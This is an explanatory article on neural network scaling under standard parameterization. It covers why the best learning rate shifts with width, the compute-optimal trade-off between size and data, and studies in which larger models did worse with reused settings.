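# Do larger neural networks reliably improve under standard parameterization? Model size, training dynamics and non-monotonic results

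## What is standard parameterization, and why expect a larger model to be better?

Standard parameterization (SP) is the usual way to set up a neural network for training. It scales each layer's random initial weights by the number of inputs the layer receives, and it uses one learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for every layer. Networks trained this way usually predict better as they grow, and developers of large language models plan their budgets around this trend. But a larger network sometimes finishes training with worse results than a smaller one, or results improve with size up to some point and then decline, which is known as non-monotonic scaling. The cause may be a training setting that doesn't work at the larger size, a shortage of data, the nature of the task, or chance.

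### How training works

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (its activations), multiplies them by a matrix of adjustable weights, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Width, written n, is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. There are n² weights between two layers of width n, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, the usual measure of model size. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, width means the length of the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word). The last layer produces raw scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

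The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models it is normally cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.35 corresponds to a typical p of about one in ten. Training loss is measured on the examples the model trains on, and test loss on examples held back from training.

Training starts from random weights, the initialization, and improves them in small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to every weight w, and moves against it:

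w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes how the loss increases gradually as η falls below its best value, but sharply as η rises above it, where training becomes unstable.

Most language models train with AdamW instead. This optimizer keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and it takes the step

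w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v cancels the scale of the gradient. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, draw out the consequence: the size of an SGD update is the learning rate times the gradient, while the size of an Adam update follows the learning rate alone. The two optimizers therefore respond differently when a wider network produces smaller gradients. The last term, −ηλw, is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

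The learning rate also changes during a run. It first rises from near zero over a warmup period, because Adam's early averages rest on very few gradients and one outlier can distort them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts warmup at 1 to 5% of pretraining steps. The rate then falls, often along a cosine curve. For the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* (2025), it climbed to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, then fell towards 6 × 10⁻⁵. A newer alternative, warmup-stable-decay, holds the peak for most of the run. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses a version with warmup over the first 1% of steps and a linear decline to zero over the last 20%.

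The learning rate, its schedule, the weight decay λ and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings chosen before training. Settings that work well for one size of network may not suit another.

### One name, several recipes

A parameterization is a rule for how the initial weights, any fixed multipliers and the learning rates change as the network grows. Standard parameterization (SP) makes the variance of a layer's initial weights proportional to 1/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to the layer. A hidden unit adds up n products of a weight and an incoming activation. If the activations are about 1 in size and the weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the sum has variance nσ². Setting σ² = 1/n therefore keeps the sum's typical size near 1 at every width, while a constant σ² would let it grow like √n. He initialization, the best-known version, multiplies the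 variance by a constant suited to the nonlinear function.

This calculation covers only the moment before training. It leaves the learning rate open, and on that point authors who write "SP" mean different things:

- Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, combine He initialization with a single learning rate for all layers, which may depend on width in any way. They mean this to model the practice of tuning one rate afresh at each size.
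- Kalra and Barkeshli set the single rate to η/n and remark that other conventions differ.
- *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) uses a constant η that does not depend on width at all.
- Everett and colleagues let the name refer only to the initialization and the multipliers, and treat the learning rates as a separate choice, though they concede that formally the learning rates belong to the parameterization.

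These differences can change what a result means. Suppose someone raises the width from 256 to 8,192 and reports that η stayed the same. The optimizer used the same rate at both sizes under the constant convention, but a rate 32 times smaller in the wide network under the η/n convention. Similarly, Everett and colleagues report good results for "standard parameterization" with per-layer learning rates, where the embedding, hidden and output layers have different rates, each scaled with width by its own rule. Haas and colleagues would not call this recipe SP.

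Practice is even looser. *DepthBench* (2026), a study of how transformers use their depth, follows a common default and draws the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, which matches 1/√n only at a width of 2,500. Its models are "standard" in the everyday sense, with a conventional initialization and one learning rate, but their initialization does not follow the 1/fan-in rule as width changes.

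The main alternative to standard parameterization is maximal update parameterization (μP), which sets each layer's initialization and learning rate so that every layer learns at a pace independent of width. It is meant to allow hyperparameter transfer, where engineers tune the settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one with little loss of quality.

### A wider network contains the narrower one

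A simple mathematical argument underlies the expectation that size helps. A network with one hidden layer of n units computes f(x) = v₁φ(u₁·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x), where φ is the nonlinear function. If we add one more unit and set its outgoing weight to zero, the new network computes the same f. Every function available at width n is therefore available at width n + 1, so if L*(n) is the lowest training loss that any choice of weights achieves at width n, then L*(n + 1) ≤ L*(n).

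*Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version for fully connected networks of any depth. Adding a neuron with zero incoming weights, zero outgoing weights and an arbitrary bias leaves the output unchanged for every input. So does splitting a neuron into two copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's.

Transformers need more care because some of their operations depend directly on width. Gesmundo and Maile (2023) work out each case in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*. Widening the internal layer of a feed-forward block requires only zeros in the new rows of its second weight matrix. Lengthening the token vectors from h to ĥ also affects the normalization step, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square value. The added zeros lower that value, so the original entries come out too large by a factor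 of √(ĥ/h). Multiplying the normalization gains by √(h/ĥ) corrects this. Depth can be added in a similar way. Each transformer layer adds its result to its input, so a new layer whose output weights are all zero leaves its input unchanged.

Containment means only that the larger network has some setting of its weights that does as well as the smaller network. The optimizer has to find such weights in a limited number of steps, starting from random values rather than a copy of the smaller network. If a wider network ends with a higher training loss than a narrower one, better weights existed but the optimizer did not reach them in time.

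A wider network may be easier to optimize. Zhang and colleagues show that it has a counterpart to every critical point of the narrower one, where the gradient is zero and training could stall. The number of directions in which the loss curves downward at such a point may grow in the wider network but never shrinks, which gives the optimizer more ways out. They offer this as a possible explanation of why wide networks are often easy to train. But the result doesn't account for the learning rate, which can spoil a run if it is too large, however many downward directions there are.

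The lowest possible test loss cannot rise with width either, because the copied network gives the same outputs on every input. But training selects weights by their training loss, and a larger network may overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its particular examples. A higher test loss can therefore come from overfitting or from a poor search for weights, whereas a higher training loss points to a poor search. For a similar reason, *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced tuning by transfer under μP, compares widths by training loss alone, to exclude the effect of regularization (measures that restrain overfitting).

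In language-model pretraining, the distinction between training and test loss often disappears. When a model trains on each text at most once, every batch is new to it, so *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) treats the smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the test loss.

### What a comparison between sizes holds constant

"The larger model did worse" can describe several different experiments. A fixed learning rate comparison trains every size with the same rate, which tests whether one setting suits all sizes. A retuned learning rate comparison tests whether the larger model is better when each size trains with the best single rate found for it. Only a retuned comparison gives evidence about what a larger model can do under SP, and only for the hyperparameters that were searched.

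Much published work falls between these two designs. *DepthBench* sweeps four learning rates for most of its architectures at 400 million parameters and reuses the best rates for models from 200 to 500 million. At 1.6 billion, it adopts 5 × 10⁻⁴, "following common practice". In one set of runs, Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the peak rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for their smallest models to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for their largest.

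Settings other than the peak learning rate can also distort comparisons between model sizes. An influential 2020 scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues trained all its models with the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. It concluded that a tenfold increase in compute should go mostly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of this conclusion to the schedule. Losses measured midway through a long schedule are too high because the learning rate has not yet come down. They also found that a cosine schedule more than 25% longer than the run noticeably harmed the result. The fixed schedule therefore made short runs look worse than they needed to, data look less useful than it was, and size look more useful. With schedules matched to run length, parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each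 for a tenfold increase in compute.

The second thing to ask of a comparison is how much training each model received. Under equal data, all sizes process the same number of tokens. Under equal steps, they take the same number of updates, which amounts to equal data only if the batch size is the same; the 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* used twice the batch size of its 7-billion-parameter sibling, so equal steps would have given it twice the data. Equal compute is a much harsher condition for the larger model. A forward pass costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass that computes gradients costs about twice as much again. For N parameters and D tokens the total is therefore

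C ≈ 6ND

With the same compute C, a model ten times larger can train on only a tenth of the tokens. Some studies instead hold the ratio D/N constant, often at 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why loss is U-shaped in size at equal compute

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and described their final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

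E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. With D constant, a larger N always lowers the predicted loss. With C constant, D equals C/(6N), so a larger N shrinks the size term and increases the data term. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that is too small underfits, and one that is too large has to train on too few tokens. The predicted loss is lowest where the two effects balance, at αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

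The original estimates of the coefficients were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Applied to a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations, for which N × D = 10²⁰, it gives these values (rounded):

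| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 333 billion | 1,100 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 2.49 |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| 2.1 billion | 47 billion | 22 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 2.35 |
| 5 billion | 20 billion | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 2.44 |

At equal compute, the 10-billion-parameter model comes out worse than the 2.1-billion one because it is trained on fewer tokens, which does not imply that its settings are wrong. If it were trained on the same 47 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 2.24, clearly better than the smaller model's, but the training would take nearly five times as much compute.

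Experiments show the same valley. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found a clear minimum in loss every time. In a direct test at 10²¹ operations, their 2.80-billion-parameter model beat a 4.74-billion-parameter model trained with the same peak learning rate and batch size. Their best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly equal compute. That comparison is less controlled because Gopher used Adam and Chinchilla used AdamW, which gave lower losses in the team's side-by-side runs. The location of the minimum has held up well. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) analyzes a different set of runs and finds that the best model size grows as C^0.52 and the best amount of data as C^0.48.

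The formula decreases in N by construction, so fitting it cannot reveal a larger model doing worse on the same amount of data. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) makes the formula more accurate by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power k, which corrects systematic errors where models are very large or very small for their data. On the paper's own runs, the average error in predicting the largest models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. The new version still decreases strictly in both N and D. Those runs also used a rule meant to give a near-optimal learning rate and batch size at each size and data budget, so that poor tuning would not distort the measurements. The resulting smooth curves describe well-tuned models and give little information about how often an ordinary recipe falls short of them.

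They also do not cover training sets so small that data must be repeated. For that case, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which, for any finite amount of data, the best achievable loss starts to rise beyond a critical model size, even with unlimited compute.

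## Do wider models reach lower loss under standard parameterization?

Wider models usually reach lower loss under standard parameterization if each width uses its own best learning rate. If all widths share one learning rate, wider models still reach lower loss when that rate is low, but a high rate can give the widest model a much higher loss than the narrowest. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) shows this most clearly, with a final loss for every combination of three widths and eleven learning rates.

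### Three widths, eleven learning rates

Lingle trained transformers with 24 layers and widths of 128, 512 and 2,048. The models have 4.7 million to 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Every model processed the same 33 billion tokens of web text in 125,000 steps, so compute grew with model size. The optimizer was Adam without weight decay. The learning rate rose for 10,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero.

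A first sweep tried five rates, each four times the last. A second sweep halved the spacing and extended the range until the loss stopped falling. These are the validation losses from both sweeps, with the best result for each width in bold:

| Learning rate | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹³ | 4.187 | 3.264 | 2.623 |
| 2⁻¹² | 4.036 | 3.127 | **2.574** |
| 2⁻¹¹ | 3.917 | 3.051 | 2.605 |
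| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.841 | 3.013 | 2.738 |
| 2⁻⁹ | 3.792 | 2.988 | 2.739 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.757 | 2.967 | 2.902 |
| 2⁻⁷ | 3.726 | **2.961** | 2.853 |
| 2⁻⁶ | **3.706** | 2.987 | 7.247 |
| 2⁻⁵ | 3.724 | 3.185 | 7.142 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.879 | 3.383 | 7.477 |
| 2⁻² | 4.030 | 7.403 | 7.314 |

At a fixed learning rate of 2⁻⁶, the losses from narrowest to widest are 3.706, 2.987 and 7.247, so the largest model is by far the worst. This rate is the best one at width 128, so an engineer who tuned the narrowest model and copied its settings to the larger ones would choose it. A loss of 7.247 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,400 for the correct token, against 1 in 41 for the narrowest model. Guessing evenly among the tokenizer's roughly 32,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.4, so the widest model learned something, but very little.

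When each width uses its best learning rate from the first sweep, wider models again reach lower loss: 3.706, 2.967 and 2.738, from narrowest to widest. But the widest model's best rate, 2⁻¹⁰, was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have worked better. At 2⁻¹², its loss was 2.574. The advantage of width 2,048 over width 512 grew from 0.229 to 0.387, so the first sweep had missed about 40% of the benefit of the extra width, although it had ranked the models correctly.

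At every learning rate up to 2⁻⁷, the wider model reaches lower loss without retuning. This ordering does not hold at the four highest rates, but the number of such rates depends on which ones Lingle chose to test and is not an estimate of how often training fails in practice.

The best learning rate also changes unevenly with width. It halves between widths 128 and 512, then falls by a factor of 32 between 512 and 2,048, although the width quadruples both times. Someone who had measured only the two smaller widths and assumed another halving would have trained the widest model at 2⁻⁸ and obtained a loss of 2.902. That is still lower than the best loss at width 512, but by only 0.059 instead of the 0.387 obtained with the best rate.

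Each of these losses comes from a single run. Lingle repeated the smallest μP models, and several variants of them, with three random seeds. Most standard deviations were below 0.01 near the best learning rate, but some exceeded 1 at rates that were too high. The repeats cover only the narrowest width and none of the full SP models, but they suggest the best losses in the table are more reliable than those close to the point of instability. For example, the loss at width 2,048 is slightly lower at 2⁻⁷ than at 2⁻⁸, but the difference may be due to chance.

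Even after retuning, the widest SP model had a higher loss than the μP model of the same width. Lingle's μP models reached 3.695, 2.953 and 2.511 on the same data, so SP trailed by about 0.01 at the two smaller widths and by 0.063 at the largest. The search was finer for SP, so tuning is less likely to explain the gap. However, the SP models also had trainable bias terms, trainable gains in the normalization layers and a different constant for scaling the attention logits. When Lingle added these features to μP one at a time, the widest model's best losses were 2.529, 2.553 and 2.525. All three are between μP's original 2.511 and SP's 2.574, so no single feature explains the whole gap.

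### The first demonstrations

*Tensor Programs V* had drawn attention to the problem two years earlier. At the time, researchers who wanted the best possible results often tuned each model separately, while many others compared models with every hyperparameter fixed, as if the best settings did not depend on size.

To test this, the team trained simple networks (multilayer perceptrons) with two hidden layers to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They used SGD, varied the width from 256 to 8,192 and trained for 20 passes through the data, which was more than enough for convergence. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest, and training sometimes diverged.

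The team then trained transformers of different widths with Adam, for five passes through WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate again changed with width, and at a fixed learning rate a wider model did not always reach a lower loss than a narrower one. Overfitting cannot explain these results, because both experiments measured training loss.

In the transformer experiment, wide SP models still had a higher loss than μP models of the same width, including at width 8,192, even with the best single learning rate for each width. The team attributed the remaining gap to the input and output layers, which need different learning rates from the hidden layers as width grows. A wide SP model can have a higher loss than its μP counterpart and still beat every narrower SP model, as Lingle's later results illustrate, so the gap does not show that SP models stop improving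 with width.

*On the Parameterization of Second-Order Optimization Effective Towards the Infinite Width* (Ishikawa and Karakida, 2023) reports similar failures with second-order optimizers such as K-FAC and Shampoo, which rescale each gradient using estimates of the curvature of the loss. When trained with K-FAC under SP with fixed hyperparameters, a perceptron of width 16,384 had lower test accuracy than one of width 512.

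The networks in that experiment trained on only 1,024 examples, so a very wide network might have overfitted. But under the μP version of K-FAC, accuracy rose consistently with width. This suggests that the settings were the problem, although better settings may also have reduced overfitting. K-FAC also has a damping hyperparameter, a constant added to the curvature estimate before the optimizer inverts it. In a separate test on a convolutional network, the best damping under SP also changed with width. Retuning only the learning rate may therefore not be enough for this optimizer.

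In their image-classification experiments, Ishikawa and Karakida tested five combinations of network, dataset and optimizer. They increased the number of channels, the equivalent of width in a convolutional network, and kept the hyperparameters fixed. Under SP, accuracy rose with every increase in width in four of the five combinations. The exception was ResNet-18 trained with K-FAC on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 66.81% to 74.96% and then fell to 74.26% at the widest setting. Under μP, the same network reached 78.26%. Ishikawa and Karakida had deliberately set the learning rate slightly low to enlarge the effect of width, but accuracy still rarely declined.

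That low rate also shows that SP can fail without becoming unstable. In the paper's experiments, SP trailed μP by the most when the learning rate was small. In a word-embedding model trained with Shampoo, accuracy on word analogies fell as width increased under SP. The paper links this drop to an embedding layer that stays at its random starting values in the limit of infinite width. Such a network trains without visible trouble even though part of it learns too little.

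### How published model families set the rate

Developers of large language models rarely train every size at the same high learning rate. OpenAI's eight GPT-3 models, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens. The peak learning rate fell with every increase in size, from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, while the width grew from 768 to 12,288. To explain this, the paper cites earlier findings that larger models typically need a smaller learning rate but can use a larger batch size.

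The batch size accordingly grew from 0.5 million tokens for the smallest model to 3.2 million for the largest. At those sizes, 300 billion tokens amount to about 600,000 updates for the smallest model and 94,000 for the largest. The actual counts were somewhat higher because each run began with a batch of 32,000 tokens and increased it to the final size over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, according to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026). GPT-3's validation loss followed a smooth power law in compute, with only small deviations. But the training recipe changed with model size, so this curve does not show how loss would have scaled at a fixed learning rate. The team did not run a full sweep at each size either.

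Later work often follows the same habit:

- *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) lowers the rate from 10⁻³ at 124 million parameters to 4 × 10⁻⁴ at 1.5 billion in its GPT-2-style models, with the same batch size throughout.
- *Learning to Focus* (2025) goes from 4 × 10⁻³ at 400 million parameters to 4 × 10⁻⁴ at 9.5 billion, with equal batches and 100,000 steps for every size. The stated aim is to keep large models stable while letting small ones converge faster. (One sentence in the paper gives the higher rate for the largest models too, which contradicts both its table of settings and this rule.)
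- *Efficient Construction of Model Family through Progressive Training Using Model Expansion* (2025) lowers the rate from 1.5 × 10⁻³ at 1 billion parameters to 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 8 billion.

The last of these also tested training without the reduction. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch was stable at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, but had severe loss spikes (sudden rises in training loss) at 1.5 × 10⁻³, the rate used for the 1-billion-parameter model. Reusing the smaller model's rate is the same kind of mistake as copying the width-128 rate to width 2,048 in Lingle's grid, but on a model several times larger.

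A single learning rate can still work over a modest range of sizes. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists the same learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁴, for models from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Much of that growth came from depth, which rose from 24 to 60 layers, while width rose only from 1,024 to 1,920.

*Depth Memory* (2026) offers a more direct check, because it retuned the rate at two sizes. For a conventional transformer, the held-out losses were:

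| Size and training data | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters, 50 billion tokens | 2.5627 | **2.5441** | 2.5465 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2.2554 | **2.2496** | 2.2633 |

The best learning rate tested is 10⁻³ at both sizes, but the optimum probably moved slightly between the grid points. A parabola fitted to each row, with the rate on a logarithmic scale, has its minimum near 1.3 × 10⁻³ for the smaller model and 0.9 × 10⁻³ for the larger. This shift hardly affects the comparison, because the larger model's loss at its worst rate is 0.28 lower than the smaller model's at its best. The rate would have to be much more than a factor of two from its optimum to reverse the order. The larger model also had twice the data, so size alone does not explain the whole difference.

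Problems arise when engineers reuse a setting at a much larger model size without testing it. A full sweep at the final size often takes too much compute, so some teams extrapolate from smaller models. *Dobb* (2026), a study of a new optimizer, sweeps learning rates on four small models, the largest with 354 million parameters. It fits a power law to the best rates and uses it to choose rates for models of 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters. This is safer than assuming that the best rate stays the same as models grow. But the best rates in Lingle's SP grid did not follow a power law, and an extrapolation from its two smaller widths would have missed the best rate at the third by a factor of 16.

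### A family trained on identical data

A recent set of Romanian language models gives an unusually controlled view of size. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, trained five models on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. The results are in bits per byte, a form of the loss that measures prediction error per byte of text (lower is better):

| Parameters | Width | Layers | Updates | Tokens per parameter | Bits per byte |
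|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 768 | 6 | 500,000 | 791 | 0.8867 |
| 560 million | 1,536 | 12 | 250,000 | 224 | 0.7427 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,304 | 18 | 125,000 | 86 | 0.6657 |
| 3.2 billion | 3,072 | 24 | 62,500 | 41 | 0.6195 |
| 6 billion | 3,840 | 30 | 62,500 | 22 | 0.5876 |

Each increase in model size lowered the loss. The largest model's batches were eight times larger than the smallest's, so it took an eighth as many updates, yet it still reached the lowest loss. None of the five runs diverged over roughly a million steps in total, and the larger models had lower loss throughout training.

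The gains shrank as the models grew. Rotaru fitted the five results with the curve 0.4366 + 0.2602/N^0.3047, where N is in billions of parameters. Its errors are below 0.0006, but a curve with three free constants can easily fit five points. Like the scaling formulas of Hoffmann and colleagues, the curve also cannot represent a larger model doing worse.

The family is weaker evidence about SP in the strict sense. Rotaru took the optimizer and learning rates from nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source training program, which assigns different rates to different groups of parameters. With this conventional-looking recipe, models improved steadily from 160 million to 6 billion parameters on equal data, but a single rate for all layers might not have produced the same result. Width, depth and batch size also changed together, so the results don't isolate the benefit of width.

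Rotaru also compared checkpoints from the same runs of the five models at equal compute, using twenty budgets between 10¹⁹ and 1.1 × 10²¹ operations. In every case, a quadratic fit put the lowest loss at an intermediate model size, which is the usual pattern. The optimal size grew with compute C as C^0.423, more slowly than the roughly C^0.5 found by Hoffmann and colleagues. Many of the checkpoints were taken while the learning rate was still at its peak, which may have biased this estimate.

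### Training curves when size helps

In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examined how the whole loss curve changes with model size in healthy runs. They trained six models, from 14 million to 472 million parameters, with batches of 0.5 million tokens for about 262,000 steps. The peak learning rate fell with size, as in the GPT-3 family, from 1.3 × 10⁻³ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. They also analyzed two existing OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴.

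When both axes are logarithmic, each loss curve consists of two nearly straight segments. The loss falls quickly at first and then abruptly slows, which the authors call loss deceleration. If the slowdown occurs at step t_d and loss L_d, the loss at a later step T is approximately

L(T) ≈ L_d · (t_d/T)^r

where r is the rate of improvement after the slowdown. The measurements for six of the eight models were:

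| Model | Step of slowdown (t_d) | Loss at slowdown (L_d) | Later rate (r) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78 million | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 285 million | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.025 | 2.87 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Larger models generally reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. Doubling the number of steps lowers the loss by about 0.9% when r = 0.013 and by 3.6% when r = 0.053. Not every measurement follows this trend. For example, the 472-million-parameter model slows down at a slightly higher loss than the 285-million-parameter one, but it improves faster afterwards and finishes with a lower loss.

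Much of the advantage appears almost immediately. At step 32, when the learning rate had barely begun to rise, the 37-million-parameter model's loss was already 0.76 lower than the 14-million-parameter model's. The gap was 0.45 at step 8,192, just after the slowdown. The authors attribute the early gains to larger gradients in larger models. However, a model with a large early advantage can still end with a poor loss, because a learning rate that is too high may harm training only once warmup brings it to its peak.

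To explain the slowdown, Mircea and colleagues looked at how the loss changes on individual tokens. An update that improves some predictions may worsen others. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i, they measure the cancellation as

D = 1 − |ΣΔℓᵢ| / Σ|Δℓᵢ|

Suppose one token's loss falls by 0.10 and another's rises by 0.08. The net change is 0.02 out of a total movement of 0.18, so D is about 0.89. In their models, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 during the slowdown, which cut the overall improvement by a factor of ten. The average size of the changes on individual tokens shrank by a factor of only 1.5, so cancellation was the main cause of the slowdown. Afterwards, cancellation was weaker in larger models, possibly because they have more parameters on which the gradients from different tokens agree.

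In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) connect this kind of interference to rare material in the training data. They first trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks, some much more frequent than others. In their mathematical model, each task has several features. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task, and the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A narrow network uses its capacity on common tasks, and widening it makes room for rare ones.

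A further experiment showed how networks lose rare tasks. The researchers withheld one task for 1,280 steps and then presented it in a concentrated batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned part of the task from each batch but forgot it when training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks retained more between batches and built on it.

The pattern also appeared in language models. Huang and colleagues pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with artificial tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and their gradients from different tasks interfered less with each other. The artificial tasks were chosen because performance on them improves steadily with size, so the experiments explain what extra width contributes when training succeeds, but not why an unsuitable learning rate can erase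 that benefit.

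## Why does the best learning rate change with width?

The best learning rate changes with width because each unit sums contributions from all the units in the previous layer. At initialization these contributions are random and mostly cancel. After a training step they tend to add up instead, so changing each weight by the same amount has a larger total effect in a wider network. A lower learning rate can offset this, but some layers do not compute such a sum, and they learn more slowly at the lower rate.

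### Random sums and aligned sums

The sum of n independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, is zero on average and has a typical size of √n, because the n variances add up to n. If the numbers average 0.5, the sum is about 0.5n. For n = 10,000, the first sum is typically about 100 and the second about 5,000. More generally, a sum of independent terms grows like √n if their mean is zero and like n if it is not. *Tensor Programs V* derives its rules for width from these two facts.

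A hidden unit computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from its weights and incoming activations. Before training, these products have random signs, and SP's initial weights of about 1/√n keep the sum near 1.

The change made by a gradient step is different. The gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ is δxⱼ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's sum. SGD therefore changes wⱼ by −ηδxⱼ. If the same activations arrive again, the sum changes by

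−ηδ(x₁² + … + xₙ²)

The squares cannot cancel, so with activations of about 1 the bracket is about n. For another example with activations x′, the bracket becomes x₁x′₁ + … + xₙx′ₙ, which also grows like n if the two examples activate the units in partly similar ways. The update is then aligned with the activations, meaning it points in a similar direction to the vector it multiplies.

Random weights can be as large as 1/√n, where n is the width, and still keep a unit's sum near 1, but an aligned update can change each weight by only about 1/n. At width 10,000, that means initial weights of about 0.01 and changes of about 0.0001.

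### One SGD step in a two-layer network

*Tensor Programs V* uses the linear network f(x) = (V·U)x, with one input, n hidden units and one output, to illustrate the problem. Under SP, the entries of U have variance 1, because each hidden unit has a single input, and the entries of V have variance 1/n. V·U is a sum of n random terms of typical size 1/√n, so the initial output for x = 1 has a typical size of 1 at every width.

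One SGD step adds a multiple of U to V and the same multiple of V to U:

V′ = V + θU and U′ = U + θV

For x = 1, θ is the learning rate times the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The new output is

V′·U′ = V·U + θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is the sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. V·V is the sum of n squares that average 1/n, so it is about 1. The last term is negligible when θ is small. The output therefore changes by about θ(n + 1). With θ = 0.01, the change is 1.3 at width 128 and 20.5 at width 2,048.

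If the loss is half the squared error, θ equals η times the difference between the target and the output, and one step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(n + 1). The best learning rate for a single step is therefore 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0078 at width 128 and 0.00049 at width 2,048. If we use the first rate at width 2,048, the output overshoots the target and ends up about 15 times as far from it as it began.

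The lower rate fixes the output, but the two layers still contribute very unequally to its change. The change in V contributes θn, while the change in U contributes only θ, so the input layer accounts for 0.8% of the change in the output at width 128 and 0.05% at width 2,048. μP avoids this by making the initial V smaller, dividing V's learning rate by n and multiplying U's by n. Each layer then contributes about θ at any width.

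### The same calculation for Adam

On Adam's first step, the ratio m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so every weight moves by about η. The gradient δxⱼ has the sign of δ times the sign of xⱼ. If the unit receives the same activations again, all the weight changes therefore push its sum in the same direction, and the sum changes by η(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), which is ηn for activations of size 1. If the weight changes were unrelated to the activations, the sum would change by only about η√n.

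At a learning rate of 0.001, a hidden unit's sum moves by these amounts in one step:

| Width | Aligned update | Unaligned update |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.011 |
| 512 | 0.51 | 0.023 |
| 2,048 | 2.0 | 0.045 |
| 8,192 | 8.2 | 0.091 |

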